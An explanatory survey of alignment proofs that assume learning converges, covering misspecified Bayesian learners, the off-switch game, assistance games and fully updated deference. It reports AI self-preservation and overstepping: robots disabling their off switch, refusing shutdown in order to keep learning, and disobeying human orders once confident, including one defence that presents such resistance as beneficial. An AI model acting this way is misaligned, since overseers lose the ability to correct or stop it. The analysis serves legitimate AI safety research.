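# Alignment guarantees that assume learning converges

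## What it means for learning to converge, and what learners do when it fails

An alignment guarantee is an argument, usually a mathematical proof about a simplified model, that an AI system will act in ways the people around it would endorse. Designers cannot write down everything about what people want or how the world works, so many of these arguments assume a system that starts out uncertain and improves its estimates from evidence. Whether the system is safe then depends on where those estimates end up. Researchers have proved results of this kind for machines that infer preferences from behaviour, machines that let people switch them off, and general-purpose agents that start out knowing almost nothing about their environment.

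Suppose a household robot does not know which of the papers on its owner's desk it may throw away. While it is in doubt it asks, and when the owner says "stop" it stops, because "stop" is evidence about what the owner wants. The off-switch game, the best-known formal argument for deference, works in roughly this way. Each answer teaches the robot something, so it asks less and less. The argument that this is safe assumes that by the time the robot stops asking, it has learned what the owner wants. But if the designers gave it only two ideas of what an owner might care about, a clear desk or a complete set of tax records, and this owner cares about old letters, enough evidence can still make the robot sure of one of the two. It will then stop asking, just as it would if it were right, and its probabilities will not show that it is wrong.

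### Bayesian updating and the four conditions

Most of the theory describes learning in Bayesian terms. A learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which gives the probability of each one. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation. After an observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave that observation, then rescales so that the total is one. This gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation. With two hypotheses, it is simpler to track the odds. If one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads at 0.6 and the other at 0.3, each head doubles the odds in favor of the first.

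Statisticians call a learner consistent if its estimates approach the truth as data grow. For a learner that also has to act, and to do well by acting, four conditions matter:

- Realizability: the truth is one of the hypotheses to which the learner gives positive probability. If no hypothesis is true, the learner is misspecified.
- Identifiability: enough data of the kind the learner receives would single out the true hypothesis.
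- A fixed target: the thing the learner is estimating stays the same while it learns.
- Survivable mistakes: no error along the way destroys value for good before the learning is done.

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that game theorists call realizability a "grain of truth". Realizability may be an unrealistic assumption in ordinary machine learning, but it is at least coherent there, and it may not be when players model one another.

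### In the limit, by a date, at every moment

Guarantees about learners vary widely in strength. An asymptotic guarantee concerns the limit of infinite time. For example, the guarantee that "the posterior probability of the truth tends to one" can hold even if the learner is still badly wrong a hundred years from now.

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with a stated benchmark policy, usually the best policy for its actual environment. A regret bound lets a designer calculate how many rounds are enough to bring the average loss down to a tolerable level. For example, if a theorem caps total regret over T rounds at 10√T, the average loss per round is at most 10/√T, so a million rounds are enough to bring it down to 0.01.

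The cap on regret covers only environments in the hypothesis class, though. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post that compares standard learning theory with a newer alternative, illustrates this with a policy that chooses between two actions, one of which always has a higher loss. In every hypothesis the learner considers, each observation depends only on the action just taken. The policy plays the worse action as long as the observations alternate (0, 1, 0, 1), then switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. In every environment in the class, the pattern breaks quickly, so the policy plays the worse action for fewer than three rounds on average and has low regret. In an environment outside the class where the observations always alternate, it plays the worse action forever. The post acknowledges that the example is contrived,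 and one can reasonably ask why any training process would produce such a policy. Still, a proof of low regret does not rule it out, and a broader class would only shift the failure to a less obvious pattern.

The strongest kind of guarantee holds at every moment, and Bayesian prediction has one. Demski and Garrabrant describe it by treating the hypotheses as experts. A learner that gives hypothesis h prior probability π(h) must assign any sequence of evidence at least π(h) times the probability h assigns it. The learner's total logarithmic loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happens) therefore never exceeds that of h by more than log(1/π(h)), which is about 6.9 in natural logarithms for a hypothesis with a prior of one in a thousand. This bound holds at any time and on any data, and the argument for it does not assume realizability.

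This guarantee is real but narrow, because it only compares the learner with its own hypotheses, which may all be poor, and it only covers predictions. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for the actions of AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers every computable environment, require realizability. Without it, they warn, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden variables may be wrong. Errors about hidden variables matter for alignment because a person's values are a hidden variable.

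### When no hypothesis is true

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where a posterior goes in this case. The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis Q predicts data that really come from P:

D(P‖Q) = the average, over data drawn from P, of log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when Q matches P and positive otherwise. It is not an ordinary distance, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. It matters for learning because, by the law of large numbers, the log-odds between two hypotheses after n independent observations are roughly n times the difference in their divergences from the truth. Any hypothesis with a larger divergence than the best available one therefore loses its posterior probability exponentially fast. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning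 and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, tie the rate to the size of the gap in divergence. Only the hypotheses closest to the truth keep their probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to much larger models.

Suppose a learner observes flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6, with equal prior probability. Both are false, but the divergence from the truth is about 0.087 for 0.3 and about 0.020 for 0.6, so the learner should come to favor 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 2, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. After 100 flips with exactly 50 heads, the odds are (8/7)^50, or about 794 to 1. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, they are about 10^29 to 1. The learner's arithmetic is correct, but it becomes all but certain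 that the chance is 0.6 after seeing heads exactly half the time, because its hypotheses don't include a fair coin.

Closeness here means how well a hypothesis predicts observations, regardless of the consequences of being wrong. The posterior would still settle on 0.6 even if acting on 0.6 led to disaster and acting on 0.3 led to a small inconvenience.

If the hypotheses are instead 0.4 and 0.6, they are equally far from the truth. Each head adds log(1.5), about 0.405, to the log-odds on 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Because the coin is fair, the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. The walk returns to zero again and again, but it spends most of its time further and further away. After 100 flips, a typical surplus of ten heads or tails gives odds of 58 to 1. The chance that the learner is more than 99 percent sure of one of its hypotheses is roughly 91 percent after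 10,000 flips and about 99 percent after a million. The learner never stops switching between the two hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo give the same example with 0.25 and 0.75 and credit it to Berk, who had shown that the posterior need not converge in any sense.

More data makes this learner more confident but no more accurate. An observer who checked it at a random late time would almost always find it nearly certain, and might well conclude that it had finished learning.

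Learning can also fail without any swings. In *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a post on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, a learner estimates the mean of some data on the assumption that their variance is 1, when it is 2. Its estimate of the mean converges to the right value, but it also becomes certain that the data follow a bell curve with variance 1, even as the sample variance converges to 2. Any competent statistician would notice the mismatch by comparing the fitted model with the data. As the post says, that check is not part of formal Bayesian inference, so a proof about a Bayesian learner can't rely on it unless the designer builds it in.

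Changing the updating rule helps to some extent. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) study a learner that moves only part of the way from its current belief to the Bayesian one, with steps that shrink as data accumulate (for example, 1/n at observation n). With finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, they prove that its predictions converge to the best mixture of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the best single hypothesis. In both coin examples, the slow learner predicts the fair coin exactly by putting one third of its weight on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6, or half each on 0.4 and 0.6. Its predictions can be accurate only if some mixture is accurate, and no mixture of 0.6 and 0.9 equals 0.5. Even a learner that predicts well may not identify what produced the data, which a machine meant to learn someone's values may need to do.

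### Data that cannot decide, targets that move, mistakes that last

Identifiability can fail even when the learner's hypotheses include a true one. In an example from Belot (2013), a learner watches an endless series of coin tosses and tries to infer both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but not the denomination, because a nickel and a dime with the same bias give every sequence the same probability. Updating by Bayes' rule therefore never changes the odds between them. If the prior was spread out, the learner remains unsure of the denomination, which makes the failure visible. But if the designer's prior favoured dimes by a thousand to one, the learner will stay confident that the coin is a dime without any evidence for it.

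Learning can also fail to converge because the true value changes. In the earlier example with hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6, if the coin has a 0.3 chance of heads for the first 1,000 flips, the log-odds reach about 184 in favour of 0.3. If the coin is then swapped for one with a 0.6 chance, evidence for the new value accumulates at about 0.19 per flip. The learner needs about 957 flips to return to even odds, and for more than 900 of them it is over 99 percent sure of the old value. Recovery takes longer when the learner has gathered more evidence for the old value. A designer can make the learner discount old data at a constant rate, but then it never settles on the exact value, even if the coin never changes.

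People are hard to learn about because they respond to the learner. Esponda and Pouzo note that theories of learning in games usually have each player treat the others as repeating one fixed, possibly random, strategy. This assumption makes learning tractable, but it is generally false while the players are still learning and becomes roughly accurate only if play settles down.

One condition for learning to converge is that the learner's mistakes are survivable. Statistics can mostly ignore this condition, because a bad estimate in a textbook problem does no lasting harm. It fails when there is a trap, a state from which lost value can never be recovered. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents the standard example, in which there are two possible worlds and the learner makes a single choice on the first turn. In the first world, the left door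 leads to the best possible outcome forever and the right door to the worst. In the second, the doors are reversed. The learner's hypotheses include the truth, and its first observation will reveal which world it is in, but only after it has chosen a door. A policy that picks the left door with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p of everything at stake in the first world and p in the second, so its expected loss is at least half in one or both worlds.

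Learning theorists call a hypothesis class learnable if a single family of policies has regret that vanishes in every environment of the class as the agent grows more patient. The two-door class is not learnable. Roughly, a class is learnable when no short mistake does too much damage in any of its environments. A typical sufficient condition is that there are finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other. Many theorems assume this. The post notes that the real world is full of traps, such as death, and that learning theory has no good account of what an agent should do about them.

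### Learners whose actions choose their data

In the coin examples, the learner's beliefs don't affect what data it receives. An agent that acts also determines what it observes, and this can leave it permanently wrong in two more ways.

Learning can fail to converge on the truth even when the agent makes no false assumptions. Suppose a safe machine pays 0.5 every round, and an untried machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The agent initially considers good and bad equally likely, and it values a reward in the next round at 0.9 of the same reward now. Switching to a good machine gains at most 0.1 a round, worth 1 in total, while a single try of a bad one loses 0.2 on average. Once the agent's probability that the machine is good drops below one in six, another try isn't worthwhile, even if it would reveal which kind of machine it is. Three failures at the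 start bring the probability down to about 0.157. A good machine fails three times running with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. So when the machine is good, an ideal reasoner that considers the true hypothesis still abandons it at least 6.4 percent of the time, and is right to do so given what it knows. It then collects no more data, so its belief stays at 0.157.

Economists have studied this problem since Rothschild (1974). *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) gave a general treatment, showing that under broad conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but the limit need not be concentrated on the truth. For some classes of problem, incomplete learning is optimal. Of the four conditions, identifiability is the one that fails, because the data the agent chooses to collect no longer let it distinguish between its hypotheses. More exploration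 would fix this, but the agent has correctly judged that it would lose more by exploring than it would gain. The people relying on the agent might judge that tradeoff differently.

The other way learning can fail is through misspecification, which exploration does not fix. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a seller who is learning about demand. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo work through, the seller can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price is better, with average revenue of 68 rather than 20. The seller believes that average sales follow a straight line, α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has α = 42 and β = 4, just outside the ranges the seller considers possible.

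Suppose the seller charges 2 for a long time. The only permitted line that fits sales of 34 at that price is α = 40, β = 3, which predicts sales of 10 at the high price and hence revenue of 100. The seller therefore raises the price, but sales turn out to be 2. After enough periods at the high price, every line that fits predicts revenue of between 53.6 and 60 at the low price, against 20 at the high one, so the seller lowers the price again. The seller keeps switching, but the frequencies settle, with the high price charged one time in 36, and the seller ends up believing in a line that makes the two prices look equally good. Misspecification here causes endless cycling and a wrong belief, yet average revenue is about 66.7, only 2 percent below the best available, so a failure of convergence is not always a catastrophe.

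Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed a general theory of cases like this. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief, and its belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured on the data its own behaviour generates. They prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. They do not prove that behaviour will converge, and the agent can do badly in an equilibrium.

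Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter includes an example of an overconfident worker. The worker's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise, and the cost of effort is half its square. True ability and the true return are both 1, so the best level of effort is also 1. The worker is convinced that their ability is 2 and tries to learn the return. At effort 1, they expect an average output of 3 but get 2, so they conclude that the return is two thirds and reduce their effort to match. At the lower effort, the ability they wrongly believe they have makes up a larger share of expected output, so their estimate of the return falls again, to about 0.625. Effort and the estimated return both converge to 0.618, so learning leaves the worker with a worse level of effort than they started with.

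A nearly correct model sometimes gives nearly correct results. In the overconfidence model, for example, the error disappears as the worker's view of their own ability approaches the truth. But Frick, Iijima and Ishii, whose work Esponda and Pouzo review, found that learning can fail completely even when the model is only slightly wrong. In their example, an agent wants to know whether its ability is low (say 0.2) or high (0.4). It succeeds with probability effort × ability plus a base rate, which is 0.30 but which the agent takes to be 0.25. Its true ability is low. As the agent becomes sure of either answer, it has less left to find out, and its effort drops towards zero. At an effort of 0.1, the true success rate is 0.32, while the low-ability hypothesis predicts 0.27 and the high-ability one 0.29. The false hypothesis fits better, so the agent's beliefs move away from the truth whenever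 they get close to it. Shrinking the error in the base rate without eliminating it only lowers the effort at which the problem begins. In the limit, the agent is certain that its ability is high, whatever the truth.

### A prior that includes the truth and still misses it

All this might suggest that a broad enough prior would take care of realizability. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, set out how far that is so. If the data have finitely many possible outcomes, like the faces of a die, and the prior does not exclude the truth, Bayesian estimates are consistent. For smooth families with finitely many parameters they are consistent exactly when the truth lies in the support of the prior, meaning that every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. (When hypotheses form a continuum, no single one need have positive probability, and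 neighbourhoods take over that role.)

With infinitely many parameters, a prior can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution and the posterior can still converge to a different one. Freedman constructed an example in which the data are positive integers and the learner considers every probability distribution over them. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, but the learner becomes certain that it is geometric with parameter 3/4. This can happen because two distributions count as neighbours here if they nearly agree on, say, the first thousand integers, whatever they do further out. A hypothesis can therefore be close to the truth in this sense and still predict the data badly in the long run. Esponda and Pouzo report that it is sufficient for consistency that the prior give positive probability to every neighbourhood as measured by Kullback–Leibler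 divergence, and that this stronger condition is essentially necessary under mild regularity assumptions.

Statisticians disagree about how worrying this is. Freedman also proved that, in a topological sense of "most", most pairs of a prior and a true distribution are inconsistent. Many Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman answered with an example that uses a Dirichlet prior, a common choice for unknown distributions, to estimate the centre of symmetric noise. For certain noise distributions, the estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, each about half the time, while the ordinary average of the data gets the centre right. In the integer problem, however, some priors, including Dirichlet priors, are consistent for every possible truth. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) adds that in only one known counterexample does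 a prior satisfy the Kullback–Leibler condition but fail to converge in a stricter sense of closeness, and that counterexample depends on an intricate family of oscillating densities. So a statistician who knows what kind of problem they face can usually choose a prior that works. But Freedman (1999) found similar trouble in models with finitely many parameters, where data overwhelm the prior only once the sample is large relative to the number of parameters.

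Doob proved in the 1940s that, if any consistent estimate exists, a Bayesian's estimates are consistent for every value of the parameter outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considered this completely satisfactory if nature draws the truth at random from a known law and the learner uses that law as its prior. If the truth is instead fixed and the prior is chosen for convenience, the guarantee applies only if the truth lies outside the exceptional set, and the learner cannot tell from its prior whether it does.

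The learner with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6, for example, assumes that the coin has one of those two biases and that the evidence would eventually show which. It therefore assigns probability one to its beliefs converging. Because the coin is actually fair, the true probability that they converge is zero.

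## Proofs that a machine unsure of human preferences will defer to people

Wrong beliefs would be less dangerous in a machine that let people stop it. The basic off-switch game involves a single decision and does not require the machine to learn. Convergence matters once the machine has made many decisions and learned from each.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees its value. In each round, both players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021),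 Hadfield-Menell described the off-switch game as an example of an assistance game.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older approach, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually assuming that the person acts as if no robot were watching. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose the human can make any two items from paperclips and staples, after which the robot can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A human with θ = 0.51 who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that treated this as ordinary expert behaviour would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total reward of about 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 of reward from their own items, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total reward is 51.

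Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its own probabilities for θ. The definition of the game satisfies two of the four conditions. The robot's hypotheses include the true θ, because θ is drawn from the same prior that the robot uses, and the target stays fixed, because θ never changes. The definition does not ensure that the human's behaviour will ever identify θ, or that the robot's mistakes will be survivable. An optimal robot takes both risks into account, but only according to the probabilities its prior assigns them.

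### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question of deference to one decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (by disabling its off switch, for example), it can switch itself off, or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The rewards are as follows:

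| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's belief, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Therefore

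Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Δ is therefore never negative when the human is rational, which is the first part of Theorem 1. The second part is that Δ is strictly positive if the robot assigns nonzero probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. When the action looks good on average, Δ equals the probability that it is harmful times the average size of the harm if it is, which is the expected loss that the human's veto would prevent.

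The incentive can be very small, however. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Probability that the action is harmful | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

The theorem assumes that asking loses no value. If the robot expects the action to be worth 1 and asking loses 0.01, the robot stops asking once the standard deviation of its estimate falls below about 0.58. At that point it still gives the action a 4 percent chance of being harmful. With any other fixed loss, the robot also stops deferring once it is confident enough. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post that relaxes the game's assumptions one at a time, points out that people would want the robot to stop asking at some point, because a household robot that asked permission before picking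 up each mug would be practically useless.

Whether the robot should defer also depends on the human's competence. By Corollary 1, waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the human is rational. If the robot knows the action is worth 1 and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in a hundred, waiting loses 0.01 on average. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

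For a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and a robot with a normal belief of mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty about U and with how closely the human's choices follow U. The second is what the robot would lose if the overrides came at random. Suppose a fairly reliable human wrongly stops an action worth 1 only 1.8 percent of the time. With μ = 1, waiting gains the robot about 0.06 when the standard deviation of its belief about U is 1, but loses it about 0.02 when the standard deviation is 0.5. In the second case the robot prefers to bypass the human, even though there is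 no penalty for asking.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human sends the robot a message about their preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot can leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

### What the theorem needs

Theorem 1 compares three moves under whatever belief the robot currently holds, so it does not assume convergence. If the robot waits, the outcome is good however wrong its belief is, because a rational human decides based on the true value of U. In this respect, the theorem's safety benefit is more robust than a learning theorem's.

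Whether the robot waits depends on its belief about U. A robot that is wrongly certain that U is positive expects no gain from waiting, so any disadvantage to waiting, or any suspicion that the human might err, is enough to make it act. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot's doubt is in proportion to its actual chance of being wrong and the human's choice carries information about U. If something unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike, triggered the switch, waiting would never beat the better of the other two moves.

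*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out a further condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues flagged as a limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

Keeping a robot permanently unsure in order to preserve its deference can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of a customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A developer in a competitive market would therefore have a reason to let the robot's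 uncertainty shrink as fast as the evidence allows.

### Obedience falls as the robot learns

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a model with many rounds, in each of which the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights, θ. The human sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot treats every order as evidence about θ and takes the action that looks best under its current estimate. Nothing that happens in one round affects the situations in later ones, so the model contains no traps.

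Their Theorem 1 shows that a robot using its posterior mean as its estimate earns at least as much, in expectation, as one that always obeys. This holds in every round, whether or not learning converges, but it requires the robot's prior and its model of the human to be right, because the expectation is taken over both.

Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's estimate of θ is strongly consistent, which the paper defines to mean that the probability that the estimate exactly equals θ tends to one. Under this assumption, the robot's advantage over a blindly obedient one approaches the largest possible value, and its rate of obedience approaches the rate at which the human's orders are optimal. If a person gives the best order 70 percent of the time, the robot ends up disobeying the other 30 percent of orders, which are the mistaken ones.

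If the robot's estimate of the human's preferences, θ, settles on the wrong value, the robot still obeys only orders that are optimal under that estimate. It treats a person's objection as one more mistake. In the extreme case, Lemma 1 of Milli and colleagues shows that the robot will never carry out an order that is not optimal under any θ it considers possible. They regard an incorrect model of human preferences as almost certain in practice, and in their simulations a robot whose model left out features the human cared about obeyed less than it should.

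Theorem 3 states that the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. Its proof cites Diaconis and Freedman for the claim that the posterior average is consistent if the prior gives positive weight to the true θ. That is reasonable with finitely many weights and a correct model of the human's errors. But the robot then has to be right about both what the person wants and how the person goes wrong, and the proof only assumes the second. The proof also has a small gap, because ordinary consistency is weaker than what Theorem 2 assumes. When the weights can take any value, an estimate may get ever closer to θ without ever equalling it. The gap can probably be repaired, since an estimate close enough to θ gives the same best action except when two actions are nearly tied.

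### Fully updated deference

The same decline appears in the off-switch game if the robot can learn before it decides. Suppose its belief about U starts with a standard deviation of 2, and each observation of the human gives a reading of U with a typical error of 2. After n readings the standard deviation is 2/√(n + 1), which is 1 after 3 readings, 0.5 after 15 and 0.25 after 63. If the robot's estimate stays at 1, its incentive to defer falls from 0.40 to 0.000002 after 63 readings. In this model the standard deviation depends only on the number of readings, so a robot that systematically misreads the human grows confident at the same rate as one that reads them correctly.

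Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an example and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where much of the work on assistance games was done. In the example, an AI thinks that people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue paperclips and leaves two theories, each with a probability of one half. If the AI guesses between them, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want, and shutting down is better than guessing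 as long as they achieve more than half of what is possible by the AI's own standard. With a million theories left instead of two, people would need to achieve far less for shutting down to be the better choice.

But the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. This beats both guessing and shutting down unless a lot is lost by waiting. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist even while it is still uncertain. If none of its theories is right, it will settle on a wrong one and act on it, with no further reason to listen to people.

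Russell's main reply was that the example depends on a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips and staples. An AI that starts from a broad prior and updates gradually would act cautiously and ask permission, and should never become certain of something false. Russell added that "keep observing" is an action the AI could propose to people, and that it would do better to ask unless it was sure they would allow it. He also argued that if the AI's final utility function differed from the true one by only 0.1 percent, people would still get 99.9 percent of the achievable value, probably far more than they could manage alone.

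Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of its remaining hypotheses. He expects this average to be far from human values for any learning rule people currently know how to write down. If the rule were perfect, people would never need to stop the AI, but it still would not let them correct the rule.

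The point about when exploration stops is correct in decision theory, and it fits the earlier example, in which an agent gave up on a good machine after three failures. Russell's 99.9 percent refers to closeness in value, but a misspecified learner settles on the hypothesis that predicts most accurately.

Defenders of assistance games argue that updated deference is a mixture of two older problems, a prior that leaves out the truth and the competitive pressure to build AIs that act effectively even when their beliefs are poorly calibrated. Suppose that the true utility function is among the AI's hypotheses. The AI resists shutdown because it believes that, whichever hypothesis is true, it can do better than people would without it. If that belief is correct, shutting it down would be bad for people by their own standards, and they should be glad that it resists. If the belief is mistaken,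 the AI has made an error of fact, and more capable AIs should make fewer of those. This reply succeeds if the prior includes the truth, but otherwise greater capability won't reveal the mistake, because the AI judges its own errors using the same prior.

Another defence is that a well-specified assistant may refuse to be switched off once it is optimising a fixed reward, just as parents who cared only about their toddler's welfare would not die because the toddler wished them dead during a tantrum. On this view, people distrust fixed rewards because they expect designers to get them wrong, whereas an assistant would take enormous trouble to get its reward right. If it had a billion years ahead of it, a single question about human preferences would be worth a thousand years of work if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the future. The defence includes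 the admission that nobody knows how to specify exactly the space of rewards or the link between preferences and behaviour. In this defence, the assistance game is a mathematical description of what people want from an AI, and how to build one remains an open question. A small error in the link might still lead to a catastrophe, although there is so much evidence that people do not want to be murdered that an assistant would find it hard to get that preference wrong.

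A more qualified response is that the objection holds in the limit, but the limit may be a long way off. Uncertainty about preferences doesn't produce corrigibility once the AI has taken in all the evidence, so someone still has to find a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers want corrigibility because they doubt that anyone will find such a procedure. Before the limit is reached, however, people might always have a good enough model of human decision-making for the AI systems of the day, if research on the subject keeps pace with AI. An AI might also learn that people want to be able to correct it, which may be much easier to learn than everything they value. This response offers more time, and how much depends on how fast the AI learns.

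Astral Codex Ten says the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, which is a question about realizability and identifiability. The off-switch theorem needs neither when the robot makes a single decision, but if the robot keeps learning, its eventual refusal to defer is harmless only if both hold. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* looks for something in between, an AI that asks only when it has real doubt. In several of its modified games, a robot that declines to shut down still pauses or gathers more information, and is unlikely to go ahead with the action the human rejected. A collaborator on the post adds that the robot's uncertainty must be calibrated.

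### Doubt that no one can resolve

A robot can stop deferring even while it remains very uncertain, as an extension of the off-switch game, constructed here for illustration, shows. Let U be the sum of two independent parts. The human knows the first part exactly, while the robot's belief about it is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. Neither player can learn the second part, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. It might be a side effect that will appear only years later.

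The robot's belief about U has a standard deviation of about 2.02, and the robot gives the action a 31 percent chance of being harmful. If the human knew U, the robot would gain about 0.40 by waiting. But the human knows only the first part, K, and will allow the action whenever K is positive, since the second part averages zero. The robot is already almost sure that K is positive, so its incentive to defer, E[max(K, 0)] − 1, is only about 0.000002. That is more than 200,000 times smaller than if the human knew U, although the robot's total uncertainty is the same.

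Whether the robot defers therefore depends on how much of its doubt the human can resolve, not on its total doubt. The resolvable part shrinks as the robot learns from people, so a designer can't conclude from high total uncertainty that the robot will still defer.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this point in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their game, the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. If the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI always waits. If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits. Neither result requires anyone to know the full truth, and both hold when the human is perfectly rational and can freely communicate their decision. The second result applies to an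 AI that has learned everything a person could tell it, even if both still know very little about what the action will do.

### Algorithms that learn to assist

The results so far describe what an ideal player would do, but the ideal strategy in an assistance game is usually too hard to compute. Two papers from July 2026 give efficient algorithms with proofs. One makes convergence almost immediate, and the other avoids the need to learn a fixed goal.

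Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study games in which a single human action can reveal the goal. In their example, a human and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The first target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Standard inverse reinforcement learning does badly here because a human who wants the second shape might start with either block. Suppose the robot initially gives the first shape probability b, then sees the human place a block at the side. Even if the robot assumes a perfectly rational human, that probability rises only to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, it rises to one third, so the robot builds the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants the first shape can do nothing to prevent this.

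Their algorithm has the robot treat the human's move as a deliberate signal. A human who expects this places a block at the side for the first shape and on top for the second, and the robot becomes certain of the right goal after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the resulting robot corrigible, because the human can obtain either shape whatever the robot believed at the start. The proof applies in the limit where the human is perfectly rational. It requires the true goal to be on the robot's list and each goal to have its own signal, which the human can give without any loss.

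The human must also be acting to signal what they want. Someone who wants the second shape and is simply building it will start at the side half the time. The robot will then be certain that they want the first shape and will build that. The paper acknowledges earlier criticism that such robots may be sensitive to whether people behave as teachers, but argues that they are still more responsive to people's actions than robots that take those actions literally.

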